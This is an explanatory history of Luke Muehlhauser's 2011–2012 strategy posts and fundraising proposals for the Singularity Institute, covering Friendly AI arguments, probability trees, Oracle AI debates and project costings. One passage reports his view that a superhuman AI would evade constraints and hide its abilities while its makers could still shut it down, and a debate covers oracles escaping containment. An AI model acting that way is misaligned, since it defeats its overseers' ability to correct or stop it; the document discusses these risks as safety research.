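# Luke Muehlhauser's AI strategy writing for the Singularity Institute, 2011–2012

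## The Singularity Institute and its new director

In November 2011, Luke Muehlhauser became executive director of the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area concerned with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The following year he published two series of posts on LessWrong, a public forum on rationality and AI. "AI Risk and Opportunity: A Strategic Analysis" discussed what to do if advanced AI could either destroy human civilisation or vastly improve it. "How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction" described projects that donations to the institute could fund. Muehlhauser was also rebuilding the institute, which took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

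### The institute before 2012

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, co-founded the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original mission, quoted by Open Philanthropy in a later grant to the institute, was to help humanity prepare for the moment when machines became more intelligent than people. The institute, now called MIRI, kept the Singularity name until February 2013, according to its *Transparency and Financials*.

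Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of articles on rationality for the blog Overcoming Bias because he wanted a community that could think clearly about problems as hard as safe AI. Those articles became the first content on a new site, LessWrong. Muehlhauser recounted this history in MIRI's September 2011 *Interview with New MIRI Research Fellow Luke Muehlhauser* and called the LessWrong community an indispensable source of people and money. The institute also ran rationality training camps and a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit.

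The institute did all this on a small budget. That February, its staff told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, that total expenses were around $500,000 a year and that the Summit slightly more than paid for itself. Yudkowsky earned $80,000, the president, Michael Vassar, $60,000, the chief operating officer about $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. Visiting fellows cost another $15,000 a month, mostly in room and board. *SIAI Fundraising*, a LessWrong reader's April 2011 draft study of the institute's tax filings, traced most of the revenue to Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, and a few other large donors. That summer's fundraiser had a broader base. It raised $250,000 with no gift above $25,000, and more than forty people gave $1,000 or more. Muehlhauser reported that by September the institute had eight full-time staff, four of them researchers, at a cost of $368,000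 a year.

### The argument for its existence

Muehlhauser and Salamon made the institute's case in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a book chapter they were drafting in late 2011. It comes first among the core readings in *AI Risk and Opportunity*, the opening post of Muehlhauser's first series. The argument has three steps:

1. There is a substantial chance that people will build human-level AI before 2100.
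2. If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow.
3. What happens then depends on the AI's goals. An uncontrolled transition could destroy everything people value, and a controlled one could do enormous good.

Human-level AI here means artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs well across the range of tasks humans can do. In the September interview, Muehlhauser gave two reasons to think machines could reach and surpass that level. The first was that the brain is an information processor made of meat, which evolution happened upon first, while silicon is faster, more durable and easier to alter. The second was that machines had already overtaken people at hundreds of narrow tasks, including the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and chess.

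Muehlhauser asked his colleagues when they expected human-level machine intelligence, and published five anonymous answers in MIRI's *Q&A #2 with Luke Muehlhauser, Machine Intelligence Research Institute Executive Director* (2012). They gave it a 50% chance of arriving by dates ranging from 2045 to 2080. Their median was 2060, compared with 2050 in a 2011 survey by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's research institute at Oxford. They gave it a 90% chance of arriving by dates ranging from 2100 to 2200. All the estimates were conditional on no global catastrophe halting progress.

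In the second step, an AI as good at AI research as its makers could improve its own design, and the improved version could do the same. Capability might then rise very fast, in a hypothesised process called the intelligence explosion.

Muehlhauser liked to illustrate the third step with an AI whose goal is to maximise pleasure. It might turn most of the Earth's resources into computing machinery, killing everyone, and then fill the solar system with tiny digital minds that repeat the single most pleasurable experience. Such an AI would be working exactly as programmed, and it would have no reason to stop even though its programmers had meant something else. The institute used the term Friendly AI (FAI) for a superhuman AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. A superhuman AI whose goals are not good for humanity is an unfriendly AI (uFAI), even if nobody intended harm.

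Muehlhauser had little faith in rules or off switches. He told MIRI's interviewer that a vastly more intelligent system would find its way around any constraint, and would hide its abilities for as long as its makers could still turn it off. Even a successful shutdown would help only for the months or years until another team caught up. He concluded that people would need a Friendly AI to protect the world from unfriendly ones. This claim goes much further than the three steps above, because it takes the institute from warning about superhuman AI to wanting to build it.

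Another route was whole brain emulation (WBE), which means running a scanned human brain as software, much faster than a biological brain and with backup copies. Muehlhauser thought it important but noted that many researchers expected AI to come first, and that work on Friendly AI theory could start without huge computers. A further option was an Oracle AI, which would only answer questions and never act in the world. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, pressed this option in a conversation and emails in May 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype who was sympathetic to the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky pictured something like Google Maps, which reports a route and leaves the driving to the user. Tallinn answered that the system might do terrible damage while working out or testing its answer, and that somebody could easily attach a small program that acted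 on whatever the oracle recommended. Karnofsky agreed that an oracle would be enormously dangerous, mainly in the hands of a person who wanted power, but argued that in that case research on Friendliness would hardly affect the outcome. Tallinn largely agreed, but replied that such research could still help by making it more likely that someone built a Friendly AI first.

Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, was on the same call and had a more basic doubt. He found "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that the concepts might not apply at all to what eventually happened. Researchers at FHI accepted the concepts but were less sure of the chain of events: AI this century, then an intelligence explosion, then disaster. One of them, commenting under *AI Risk and Opportunity*, recalled that his colleagues gave each link a probability between 20% and 80%, and that the product came to 10–20%.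 That is about what one would expect, since three 50% chances multiply to 12.5%. FHI staff heard the institute's version as a claim of inevitability, and this estimate is well short of that, though a risk of that size would still justify a good deal of research.

### From visiting fellow to executive director

Muehlhauser had studied psychology at university, and he wrote a blog and hosted a podcast on which he interviewed philosophers and scientists. He came to the institute's attention through his popular posts on LessWrong, where his username was lukeprog. He was living in Los Angeles and assumed he was not special enough to apply, even as an unpaid visiting fellow, until Louie Helm, a former fellow, talked him into it over Skype. He moved to the Bay Area in April 2011. In the following months he taught at the rationality camps, wrote an introductory website on the intelligence explosion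 and led the drafting of the institute's first strategic plan. On 1 September the board hired him as a research fellow and Helm as director of development. About two months later it put Muehlhauser in charge of the institute.

The post was open because Vassar was starting a personalised medicine company. Vassar kept the title of president and, at his own suggestion, gave up his salary. Within hours of the appointment, Muehlhauser invited LessWrong's readers to send him questions, and he posted his answers on 10 December in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (lukeprog, 2011). One reader asked whether it would look bad to have a director who had so recently been an intern. Muehlhauser thought it would not, saying that the institute put people where they could do the most good and did not expect them to work their way up first. He admitted that the research team had suffered;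 on September's numbers, his promotion left it with three people.

### What readers asked

A user called quartz asked Muehlhauser what he would do about the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". He at first took this as a complaint that the institute didn't publish enough in journals, which he had made himself. In March 2011, before he was even an intern, he had argued in a post that the institute should publish in mainstream journals so that donors and other researchers would take it more seriously. After a short time in the Bay Area, he posted the opposite view. He argued that journals take four months to two years to publish a paper, that much of an author's work comes after acceptance, that reviewers dislike ideas that sound strange, and that more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts anyway.

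Muehlhauser's model for fast research was the Polymath Project. In 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers posted an unsolved problem on his blog, and 27 people solved it and a harder version in 800 comments over 37 days. Muehlhauser said that LessWrong had done much the same, though more slowly, with open problems in decision theory, the study of how to make optimal decisions. The comparison is generous to the institute, because Gowers started with a precisely stated problem and ended with a result that other mathematicians could check. Muehlhauser said in the same video that the institute still lacked the researchers and money to write up its problems in technical detail.

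quartz actually wanted a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI within 15 years, as good as the standard works on causality and computation. Muehlhauser wanted one too. He guessed that the institute had the ideas ready for 30 to 40 papers and lacked only people to write them. Another reader, bryjnar, was not satisfied and asked where the solutions were if the institute was solving the most important problems in mathematics and computer science. Muehlhauser replied, "I couldn't agree more." He granted that only one of the papers he had named as under way, on open problems in Friendly AI, could count as significant research progress. The others would summarise the current state of the field, because nobody had yet written down even the basics clearly.

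The shortage of academic standing also worried outsiders. Karnofsky had told Tallinn in May that he saw few of the technical credentials or accomplishments he would expect from people trying to innovate in AI. Tallinn, a lifelong programmer, could only vouch that the staff were very intelligent and immersed in the problems. In December, Muehlhauser said that nobody at the institute was seeking tenure or needed a doctorate, though he welcomed the prestige that FHI, a frequent collaborator, could bring to the subject. By January he was pointing to four chapters due out in academic volumes. One of the longest quarrels under the video was about his habit of saying "at Singularity Institute" without "the", which one commenter thought made the institute sound like a scam.

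Secrecy made the problem of rigour harder. A persistent critic, XiXiDu, predicted that the institute would judge most of its real progress too dangerous to publish. Another commenter, bryjnar, observed that the institute would then need evidence to attract money and researchers but be unable to show the evidence it had. Muehlhauser answered that plenty of research could happen in the open. He would withhold instructions for building dangerous systems, much as a biologist should withhold the recipe for a lethal airborne virus. But he did not think one could publish all the safety work and withhold only the engineering, because Friendly AI theory has to cover the kind of machine that can hold good goals, and many advances on such a machine would also help someone build one with bad goals. His answer to another question, in MIRI's Q&A of January 2012, probably did not reassure the doubters.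 He wrote that if the institute had a convincing private case that AGI was at most ten years away, it might tell selected supporters but not the public, to avoid setting off a race.

Hardly anyone was free to work on Friendly AI research, although there were real problems to solve. When XiXiDu asked what the institute would give Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, to do if he offered to work for free, Muehlhauser listed several: how an agent can make good decisions when it can rewrite the mechanism that makes them, how its goals can stay the same while its picture of the world changes, and how an AI could care about the world itself and not about its reward signal. Yudkowsky was spending much of his time on rationality books and on plans for a separate rationality organisation. Muehlhauser defended this as preparation for a subject in which researchers cannot test their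 ideas by experiment first, and as good recruitment. He credited Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction with perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the summer's donations. Muehlhauser's own first contribution to the theory had been a summary of recent neuroscience on how brains encode value.

A month later a reader called Bugmaster asked what the institute did, apart from growing. Muehlhauser called this "my own biggest concern right now". He wrote that much of the work was invisible, and that what supporters could see (the Summit, a few papers a year, some web pages and posts, a couple of camps) was not good enough. He also estimated that employing ten top researchers on academic salaries for a decade would cost tens of millions of dollars, and that building up the community and infrastructure to recruit them would cost between $500,000 and $3 million a year. The institute was then at about the bottom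 of that range.

One question in the December video led more directly to the 2012 posts. Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, asked whether the institute would do more research on ways to reach a good outcome without building a Friendly AI itself. Muehlhauser said yes. He and his colleagues, like researchers at FHI, had already thought a good deal about strategy, including differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. They had published very little of this thinking. Before the year ended, he listed many of the open questions in an essay, "So You Want to Save the World". In March he began the first series, whose opening paragraph included a question of Wei Dai's.

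"AI Risk and Opportunity: A Strategic Analysis":

- Early March 2012: introduction and table of contents
- 21 March 2012: "Humanity's Efforts So Far"
- 31 March 2012: "A Timeline of Early Ideas and Arguments"
- 1 April 2012: "Questions We Want Answered"
- 7 April 2012: "Strategic Analysis Via Probability Tree"
- 27 September 2013: "Intelligence Amplification and Friendly AI", a late addition

"How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction":

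- 25 May 2012: start of the series
- 6 June 2012: end of the series, the date of "Strategic research on AI risk"

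## Listing the strategic questions and trying to model them

Wei Dai asked which way people should nudge the future to give the best chance of a good intelligence explosion. Nobody can run several intelligence explosions to see which works best, so, as Muehlhauser wrote in *AI Risk and Opportunity*, people would have to predict how the technology will develop and how each possible action would change the odds. He first listed the smaller questions that the answer depends on, then summarised earlier thinking and started on a model.

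### The questions

Most of the list came from Muehlhauser's December 2011 essay, *So You Want to Save the World*, which has about a dozen questions on strategy alongside the technical problems of designing a safe AI and choosing its goals. The opening post of the series repeated them and added twelve from a workshop held after the 2011 Singularity Summit. On 1 April 2012 he published a revised, numbered list of 25 in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. He dropped three questions, including whether researchers could work on Friendly AI from a floating settlement at sea. Two of the new questions came from Wei Dai. One was how people in other fields answer strategic questions. The other was whether the people who come up with strategic insights should leave the overall decisions to others, since they might overvalue their own insights.

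Many of the questions were about forecasting. Muehlhauser thought nobody had a proven method for predicting technology over the long term, even with expert polls or prediction markets. He suggested checking old predictions to see whether the accurate ones came from people with certain traits or in certain circumstances. He also wanted to know how fast an intelligence explosion would be. Its speed depends partly on whether intelligence is mostly good algorithms or mostly accumulated knowledge, and on how many slow physical experiments an AI would need.

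Differential technological development is easy to apply to vaccines, which protect people without endangering anyone. It is harder to apply to whole brain emulation. Emulated researchers might solve Friendly AI, but the same brain research might first let somebody build a neuromorphic AI, which uses the brain's methods without copying any person and may not share human values.

Muehlhauser expected governments to race for AGI once they thought it feasible, because it would be a weapon for dominating the globe. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, had recommended in 2009 that the competitors cooperate to control its development. Stuart Armstrong, the FHI researcher who had reported his colleagues' 10–20% estimate, answered most of the opening list in one long comment. He suggested more specific measures, such as companies owning shares in one another, investment funds demanding disclosures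 about AI, and somebody rewarding researchers for publishing interim results. He also wanted military AI development to take priority over commercial and academic work, but gave no reason.

Other questions concerned secrecy. Muehlhauser had already said that safety work could also help someone build an unfriendly AI, and by April he was asking whether even decision theory and government intervention were safe to discuss. Armstrong saw little advantage in restricting most of this discussion, because so much was already public.

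The December essay described two ways the community could use its money over the next ten years. It could do research straight away, or spend seven years raising funds and improving people's reasoning, then hire more and better researchers for the last three.

Another question was how anyone could be sure that a team building a Friendly AI would be altruistic. XiXiDu, the critic from the December questions, commented on the opening post that the institute's people always seemed nice in their videos, and asked whether that was enough to trust a few of them with the power to shape the whole universe. Muehlhauser answered that it certainly was not, and that this was one of the open problems.

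### Two posts of history

The first history post, on 21 March, covered the field from Samuel Butler's worries about machines in 1863 to the institute and FHI, with long profiles of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson. One reader laughed out loud at the section about Yudkowsky, and another said the post sounded like a school history textbook. A third said it had reduced their hero worship of Yudkowsky by 20% to 40%. Near the end, Muehlhauser wrote that most research so far had gone into becoming less confused about what the problem was, and that most of the known problems were not even well defined.

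The second post, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), is a timeline that traces individual ideas up to 1993. Several of the questions on Muehlhauser's list were already decades old. Two works of 1966, one of them a novel, had described an arms race for superintelligent machines. In 1982 the statistician I. J. Good had considered building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems, including ethics. This is a reckless answer to Muehlhauser's question about which problems people could leave to an AI.

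Wei Dai doubted that the timeline had been worth writing, since knowing who first had an idea does little to help anyone decide what to do now. Muehlhauser replied that his assistants had done most of the work, that a more accurate history would discourage hero worship, and that there had been a remote chance of finding a good idea he hadn't seen elsewhere. He found none, so any new answers would have to come from new analysis.

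### The probability tree

The questions on the list depend on one another. Whether to speed up brain emulation, for example, depends on how hard Friendly AI is, how likely neuromorphic AI is and how soon anyone could build an AGI. On 7 April Muehlhauser tried to model such dependencies with a probability tree, a diagram in which each fork stands for an uncertain event and each branch has a probability.

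The first fork in Muehlhauser's tree was which of five events would come first. The five exclude one another and cover every possibility, so their probabilities add up to 1. He gave illustrative probabilities of 0.01 for Friendly AI, 0.52 for unfriendly AI, 0.07 for whole brain emulation, 0.35 for some other doom and 0.05 for anything else. To compare actions, one also needs to give each end point of a tree a value and multiply it by its probability. Muehlhauser filled in only one value, a zero for doom.

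One could extend such a tree forwards, to what happens after emulation arrives, or backwards, to the events that decide what comes first. One could also add an action, such as Muehlhauser's example of a "private push", in which a non-state group that cares about safety invests $30 billion or more in brain emulation within 30 years. The group might then achieve emulation before any government, emulate some Friendly AI researchers, and have them solve the problem before anyone built an unfriendly AI.

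A reader noticed that the probabilities in this version were wrong. Muehlhauser had labelled his branches as conditional on whether the push happens, so the probabilities for each case should have added up to 1, but the two sets did not each do so. The reader suggested starting with a fork for whether the push happens and putting a complete set of outcomes on each side. A donor needs to compare the two sides to decide whether to pay for the push.

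Muehlhauser did not go on to calculate what the push would be worth. The following calculation is not his, and it needs two more invented numbers. Suppose that emulation leads to Friendly AI 30% of the time and that no other branch ends well. The chance of success without the push is then

0.01 + 0.07 × 0.3 = 0.031.

Now suppose that the push doubles the chance of emulation coming first, to 0.14, and that the extra 0.07 comes out of unfriendly AI's share. The chance of success becomes

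0.01 + 0.14 × 0.3 = 0.052.

The gain is 2.1 percentage points for $30 billion, or about $1.4 billion for each tenth of a percentage point. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different prices:

| Assumption | Success without push | Success with push | Cost per tenth of a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.1% | 5.2% | $1.4 billion |
| Emulation leads to Friendly AI 10% of the time | 1.7% | 2.4% | $4.3 billion |
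| Emulation leads to Friendly AI 60% of the time | 5.2% | 9.4% | $0.7 billion |
| Push raises emulation only to 0.08 | 3.1% | 3.4% | $10 billion |
| Push halves emulation's success rate, to 15% | 3.1% | 3.1% | No gain |

The last row matters most because a hurried programme might well produce neuromorphic AI as a by-product, and if it cut the success rate below 15%, spending the $30 billion would make things worse. Nobody in 2012 had the data to tell 15% from 30%. Muehlhauser suspected that his own method, filling a tree with made-up probabilities, might not help much. Armstrong had already advised using scenarios instead of probability estimates for the speed of the takeoff, because there was so little data.

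One reader also thought the categories were wrong. An AI researcher with no special interest in safety might hit on a simple insight that made a system friendly, and a failed attempt at Friendly AI might produce an unfriendly AI quite different from the usual kind. A single number for "unfriendly AI" covers cases that have different causes and call for different actions. Another reader complained that Muehlhauser had explained how trees work but not how to choose the numbers.

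The tree was still useful for finding which unknowns matter most. In the example above, a better estimate of the chance that emulated researchers would succeed would help far more than a better estimate of the 0.05 for "anything else". Muehlhauser had this use in mind when he imagined a tree with hundreds or thousands of forks and software to test which inputs changed the result most, but he judged that project too large to take on then. Even the small version had little to do with the institute's own decisions, since $30 billion was about 60,000 times what it spent in a year.

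The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later used a simpler tree to estimate the risk. *AI Probability Trees* describes how he multiplied six probabilities, starting with a 65% chance that people will be able to build advanced planning AI by 2070. The product is about 5%, though he no longer fully endorses the numbers. His tree has no branch for an action like the private push, so it doesn't help in choosing between projects.

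### Would an Oracle AI buy time?

In the comments on the opening post, readers had already been arguing about actions that might change the odds. Armstrong thought Friendly AI was unlikely to be ready in time, and he wanted to explore other routes, including Oracle AI. He aimed to persuade projects that would otherwise produce an unfriendly AI to produce an oracle instead, though he did not want anyone to set out to build one.

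Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, could not see how a method that was less likely to work could be the better choice. Armstrong was considering both the chance that researchers ever arrive at a design they trust and the chance that the design then works. He would expect a Friendly AI design to work if Bostrom and Yudkowsky both approved it, but he doubted that they ever would. He thought they were more likely to agree on a proper oracle design, though it was less likely to prove safe. With invented numbers, a 2% chance of an agreed Friendly AI design that works 90% of the time gives a 1.8% chance of success, while a 20% chance of an agreed oracle design that works 20% of the time gives 4%. Armstrong's position is therefore coherent, whether or not his estimates were right.

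Wei Dai's more serious objection was that an oracle is much closer to an unfriendly AI than to a Friendly one, because somebody still has to solve ethics and it was hard to see how an oracle would help with that. Once the knowledge of how to build oracles spread, some groups would fail to contain theirs and others would deliberately turn them into systems that act on their own initiative. He questioned whether it would matter that the first AGIs were oracles if unfriendly AIs followed immediately.

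Armstrong replied that people would have an interval in which they knew superintelligence was possible and were still alive to do something about it. They might take safety seriously for the first time. They could also run experiments, whereas the designers of a Friendly AI would have to get the theory right without testing it. Wei Dai conceded that the knowledge might spread more slowly than he had assumed, especially if the first project was military, but pointed out that armed forces were no better than anyone else at network security. He asked how long the interval would last.

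Armstrong gave no figure, but he said oracles would help most if AI improved at a medium speed. In a fast takeoff there would be no time to use them, and in a slow one people would have moved on to other kinds of AI before the systems became dangerously intelligent. So the plan depended on a medium speed, and nobody knew how likely that was.

Nesov raised a different problem. If AI researchers had safety guidelines for oracles, they might think following them was enough, which would make it harder to persuade them not to build AGI at all. Armstrong answered that, in his experience, getting AI researchers to admit there might be safety problems was more than 90% of the difficulty. Nesov thought that wrongly believing the problem was solved could be worse than never noticing it.

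### Should Friendly AI research be open?

The other long argument began when Muehlhauser suggested that a Friendly AI project might look like the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where eminent scholars have high salaries and no teaching duties. Wei Dai asked how such a place could keep secrets. Muehlhauser suggested that its researchers could work only on relatively safe problems, such as coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

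Wei Dai doubted that anyone could separate the safe problems from the dangerous ones. Working out what people would want requires understanding what a preference is, which leads to decision theory and then to the question of how to reason under uncertainty about logic and mathematics. Work on any of these could also help someone build an unfriendly AI. Researchers would follow the problems into dangerous areas, and some would publish to gain an academic reputation. Wei Dai had come to suspect that his own work on decision theory was dangerous, and he was having trouble stopping.

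Muehlhauser agreed, and said that Yudkowsky did too. Yudkowsky was set on a small, private team, but Muehlhauser was still looking for alternatives. He wrote elsewhere in the thread that he was not committed to Friendly AI at all, let alone to nine researchers in a basement. This puzzled Wei Dai, who wondered why the institute, if it knew about the danger, was publishing lists of open problems and supporting associates who published openly.

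Nesov argued that research should stay open, at least for a while. He thought a closed project would be safer near the end, but would probably never get started without an open one to develop the basic theory and attract brilliant young mathematicians. There was almost no theory yet, so he thought it was too early to close the research. He accepted that the research might make an unfriendly AI more likely within any given number of years. But he thought it lowered the risk of never solving Friendly AI, which he put from memory at about 95% if people worked on the problem before brain emulation arrived and 97% if they waited.

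On those figures, early research raises the chance of eventual success from 3% to 5%. Wei Dai was thinking about other ways to succeed, in which people might first develop brain emulation or use intelligence amplification (making humans more intelligent), then solve Friendly AI from a stronger position. Open research would spoil those chances if it brought an unfriendly AI sooner. Nesov thought those chances were tiny too, because even emulated researchers would be racing against people who could build an unfriendly AI very quickly.

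The argument depends on this last estimate. If the later chance is only 3%, open research that reduces it by a tenth lowers it by 0.3 percentage points, far less than Nesov's gain of two points. If the later chance is 30%, the same reduction of a tenth loses three points, and Wei Dai is right to want secrecy. Neither had evidence for a figure. Muehlhauser said he would return to the question later in the series, when there would be room for the details.

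### Why the series stopped

After the probability tree, Muehlhauser's series lapsed for almost eighteen months. By the end of May 2012, a commenter who was almost certainly Wei Dai had noticed that Muehlhauser tended to set down the basics in preparation for "the good stuff" and then stop before reaching it. The commenter wrote this under *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki*, Muehlhauser's proposal for an online reference work. The earlier example was a series on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. The commenter did not want the whole institute to repeat the mistake on a larger scale, and Muehlhauser replied that he definitely agreed.

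Later that year, the same critic asked why neither the institute nor LessWrong had produced any good strategists. Muehlhauser admitted that the work was bogged down and gave several reasons. Two of the institute's most knowledgeable strategists had become unavailable, because Anna Salamon was launching the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the institute's spin-off for rationality training, and Shulman had taken a long unpaid leave. Muehlhauser himself had other priorities. By then, each further step in the series also relied on standard arguments that nobody had written up clearly, so he would have had to write those up first. Many of them existed only in scribbled notes, half-finished models and people's heads.

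These reasons explain the delay, but the critic thought the deeper difficulty was that nobody could weigh the many strategic arguments against one another except by intuition, which is especially unreliable on this subject. For instance, a small secret team with little time could never be very confident that its design for a Friendly AI was correct. How confident it could be matters a great deal to the choice of strategy, but the critic knew no way to calculate this and thought finding one might take several years.

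Muehlhauser pointed to the probability tree as one possible framework but repeated his doubts about made-up numbers. He thought the institute and FHI were still at the qualitative stage that normally comes before a quantitative one. In the meantime, they could recommend actions that looked promising and would also yield information, for example about how hard Friendly AI was. This is a sensible approach under uncertainty, but it leaves open which of several promising actions to fund first.

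On 27 September 2013 Muehlhauser added one more post, "Intelligence Amplification and Friendly AI", which he described as a quick sketch. It reviewed the options for someone who already believed that the world could not stay as it was and wanted to improve the odds of Friendly AI. One option was intelligence amplification, which Wei Dai had mentioned in the argument over open research.

MIRI's *New Paper*, which announced research on choosing embryos for higher intelligence, helped narrow down the options for intelligence amplification. Embryo selection would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years. Iterated embryo selection, which repeats the process using eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, could have much larger effects. MIRI thought it might be the only kind of intelligence amplification, apart from brain emulation, powerful enough to substantially change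 the odds of getting Friendly AI first. It could help only if AGI was decades away, because children born this way would have to grow up before they could do research.

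## Pricing projects for donors

Muehlhauser's second series proposed projects that the institute's donors could afford, unlike the push for brain emulation in his probability tree, which would have cost $30 billion. Each of the series' nine proposals explained how a project would lower the risk from AI. He wanted readers' criticism as well as their money. In the index post, *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction* (2012), he said that every proposal came with cost estimates. He later described the series as a list of things the institute was already doing or could start almost immediately.

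One of the nine, on building toward a Friendly AI team, was really a plan for the whole institute. These are the other eight:

| Proposal | How it would lower the risk | Price given |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarly wiki | Sets out the arguments so that newcomers can follow them and researchers can build on them | $462,000 over two years |
| Research grants | Pay established academics for papers that the institute wants but cannot write itself | $20,000 for one paper |
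| Short primers | Introduce the subject in about ten pages to people who won't read long articles | $5,000 and 80 hours of an author's time each, plus $2,000 per translation |
| "Open Problems in Friendly AI" | States the technical questions precisely enough for outsiders to work on them | $40,000, two months of Yudkowsky's time and 150 hours of Muehlhauser's |
| Research community | Survey papers, a conference and perhaps a journal bring more people into the field | $5,500 and 30 hours for one survey; none for the conference or journal |
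| Young mathematicians and computer scientists | A summer school, free books and contest sponsorship attract future researchers | About $30,000 for the summer school; none for the rest |
| Safety awareness among AGI researchers | Conversations and introductory papers make the people building AI more careful | None |
| Strategic research | Shows which actions are likely to help | None |

Two of the eight posts had no prices, and two more had large gaps in their pricing. In *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote "Cost estimate in progress" beside four projects. The $20,000 was for a grant the institute had already made. He suggested three more papers in the same post but did not price them, and said he didn't necessarily think they would be good investments.

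### A wiki for $462,000

*A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* proposed the most expensive of the eight projects, an online reference work. Muehlhauser had in mind something like Scholarpedia, an encyclopedia written by experts. The institute's researchers would edit the wiki and choose its authors. Articles would not go through formal peer review, but their authors would keep revising them as experts commented.

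Muehlhauser listed more than a hundred possible articles, and expected most to contain research that people like Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Shulman and Armstrong had never written up, even in a blog post. Anyone who wanted a clear picture of the problem had to read several books and hundreds of articles and posts, fill in the missing steps, and then talk to these people for dozens of hours. Muehlhauser thought even a long paper could not replace this, because readers get stuck at different points. Someone unsure when AI will arrive needs the material on forecasting, while someone who expects it soon can go straight to the reasons confining it might fail.

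The budget had three parts:

- $48,000 for 1,920 hours of the institute's staff time
- $384,000 for remote researchers, the part-time contractors who reviewed literature and wrote for the institute, at $16,000 a month for 24 months
- $30,000 for designing, building and hosting the site

In the first line, Muehlhauser mistakenly described the 1,920 hours as 80 hours a week for 24 months, which would be about 8,300 hours. As a reader pointed out, he must have meant 80 hours a month. The $48,000 fits 1,920 hours at $25 an hour. That rate is about $52,000 a year for a full-time employee, close to the salary of the institute's chief operating officer. At the same rate, 80 hours a week would have cost about $208,000, bringing the project total to about $622,000.

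The correct total, $231,000 a year, was still nearly half of what the institute had been spending in early 2011, and it worked out to roughly $4,200 an article. The remote researchers accounted for 83% of it, but one reader was more bothered by the $30,000 for the site. Allowing $500 a month for hosting, the reader calculated that the remaining $18,000 would buy 720 hours of staff time, and thought this was far too much for setting up a simple site with free software. Another reader replied that running an active online community takes much more work than people expect. The volunteer who cleared spam from LessWrong's existing wiki spent five to fifteen minutes a day on that task alone.

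### How much risk would the money remove?

Kaj Sotala, one of the institute's remote researchers, found the wiki promising but said he could hardly judge it without knowing what else the money could fund, since almost any project can sound attractive and a donor wants the most useful one. Muehlhauser agreed and quoted the comment in his next post, *Funding good research* (2012). By early June Sotala had his list of alternatives, but he still couldn't choose between them because Muehlhauser had estimated the cost of some projects but not how much any of them would reduce the risk.

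To compare projects, a donor has to divide each project's cost by the reduction in risk. If the wiki lowered the chance of disaster by 0.01 percentage points, the price would be $4.6 million per tenth of a point, far less than the $1.4 billion in the brain emulation example. If it lowered the chance by only 0.00001 points, the price would be $4.6 billion. Both reductions are invented, and nobody in 2012 could have said which was closer to the truth.

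Muehlhauser could have used a more modest measure, such as the number of researchers each project would bring in. He expected the wiki to help with this. In his experience, a very good mathematician might spend a dozen hours or more reading about AI risk, become interested, and then contact nobody. Those who did get in touch often found that the institute's picture of AI risk made no sense, and staff had to explain parts of it that nobody had written up. If the wiki had brought in three researchers who would otherwise have stayed away, each would have cost $154,000. If the summer school had brought in just one, the figure would have been $30,000. These numbers of researchers are still guesses, but the institute could have checked them after a few years.

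One reader asked whether the summer school, SPARC, would be more effective than existing mathematics camps where the institute could look for talent later. Someone at the institute answered that the other camps didn't teach rationality or put students in touch with the institute, and asked how the reader would measure effectiveness. The reader wasn't sure what a good measure would be.

Dollar prices also left out the scarcest resource, Yudkowsky's time. Nobody knew the open problems in Friendly AI better than he did, so the institute could not simply hire someone else to replace two months of his work. Muehlhauser didn't put a price on those months or say what Yudkowsky would otherwise do with them.

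A donor also had to consider what other organisations would do with the same money. In *Strategic research on AI risk* (2012), Muehlhauser conceded that FHI probably had an advantage over the institute in strategic research for as long as it kept working on AI. FHI had already produced a detailed roadmap for whole brain emulation and *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book of essays on dangers to civilisation. The concession was candid for an appeal for donations, and it gave anyone who mainly wanted strategic research a good reason to support FHI instead. But Muehlhauser had limited the series to the institute's own projects and left other organisations to describe theirs, so readers could not compare the institute with FHI.

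### Cheaper ways to write things down

Wei Dai would have spent the wiki money differently. In the comment where he complained about Muehlhauser's unfinished series, he also suggested writing up the unpublished ideas as blog posts or papers, improving LessWrong's existing wiki, and trying to make AI risk a proper academic discipline. Muehlhauser replied that all three were planned or under way: Shulman was putting some of his ideas on his blog, the remote researchers would get to the LessWrong wiki, and Muehlhauser was writing a survey of the field with Sotala and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

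Armstrong, who ran a private wiki at FHI that had not been a great success, was also doubtful. He thought a dozen well-maintained pages at most, with links to more advanced material, would do nearly everything the institute wanted. Muehlhauser answered that FHI had never spent enough on its wiki to keep it active, whereas he would pay people to write. He did not think he could rely on volunteers, because far fewer than one in five of those who offered to help turned out to be useful. When asked whether money would keep a wiki going, he said he was not 100% sure, and he told Armstrong that the suggestion of a smaller version might be right.

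One reader thought the cheap options were not enough, pointing out that when an author repairs a weak argument in a later paper, newcomers have to find and read both. The reader wanted a single document that the institute kept up to date. It could begin on the existing LessWrong wiki and move later to the institute's own site, because the institute would want the final say over its contents. This seems the best plan anyone offered, since the institute could see whether people used the first articles before paying for the rest.

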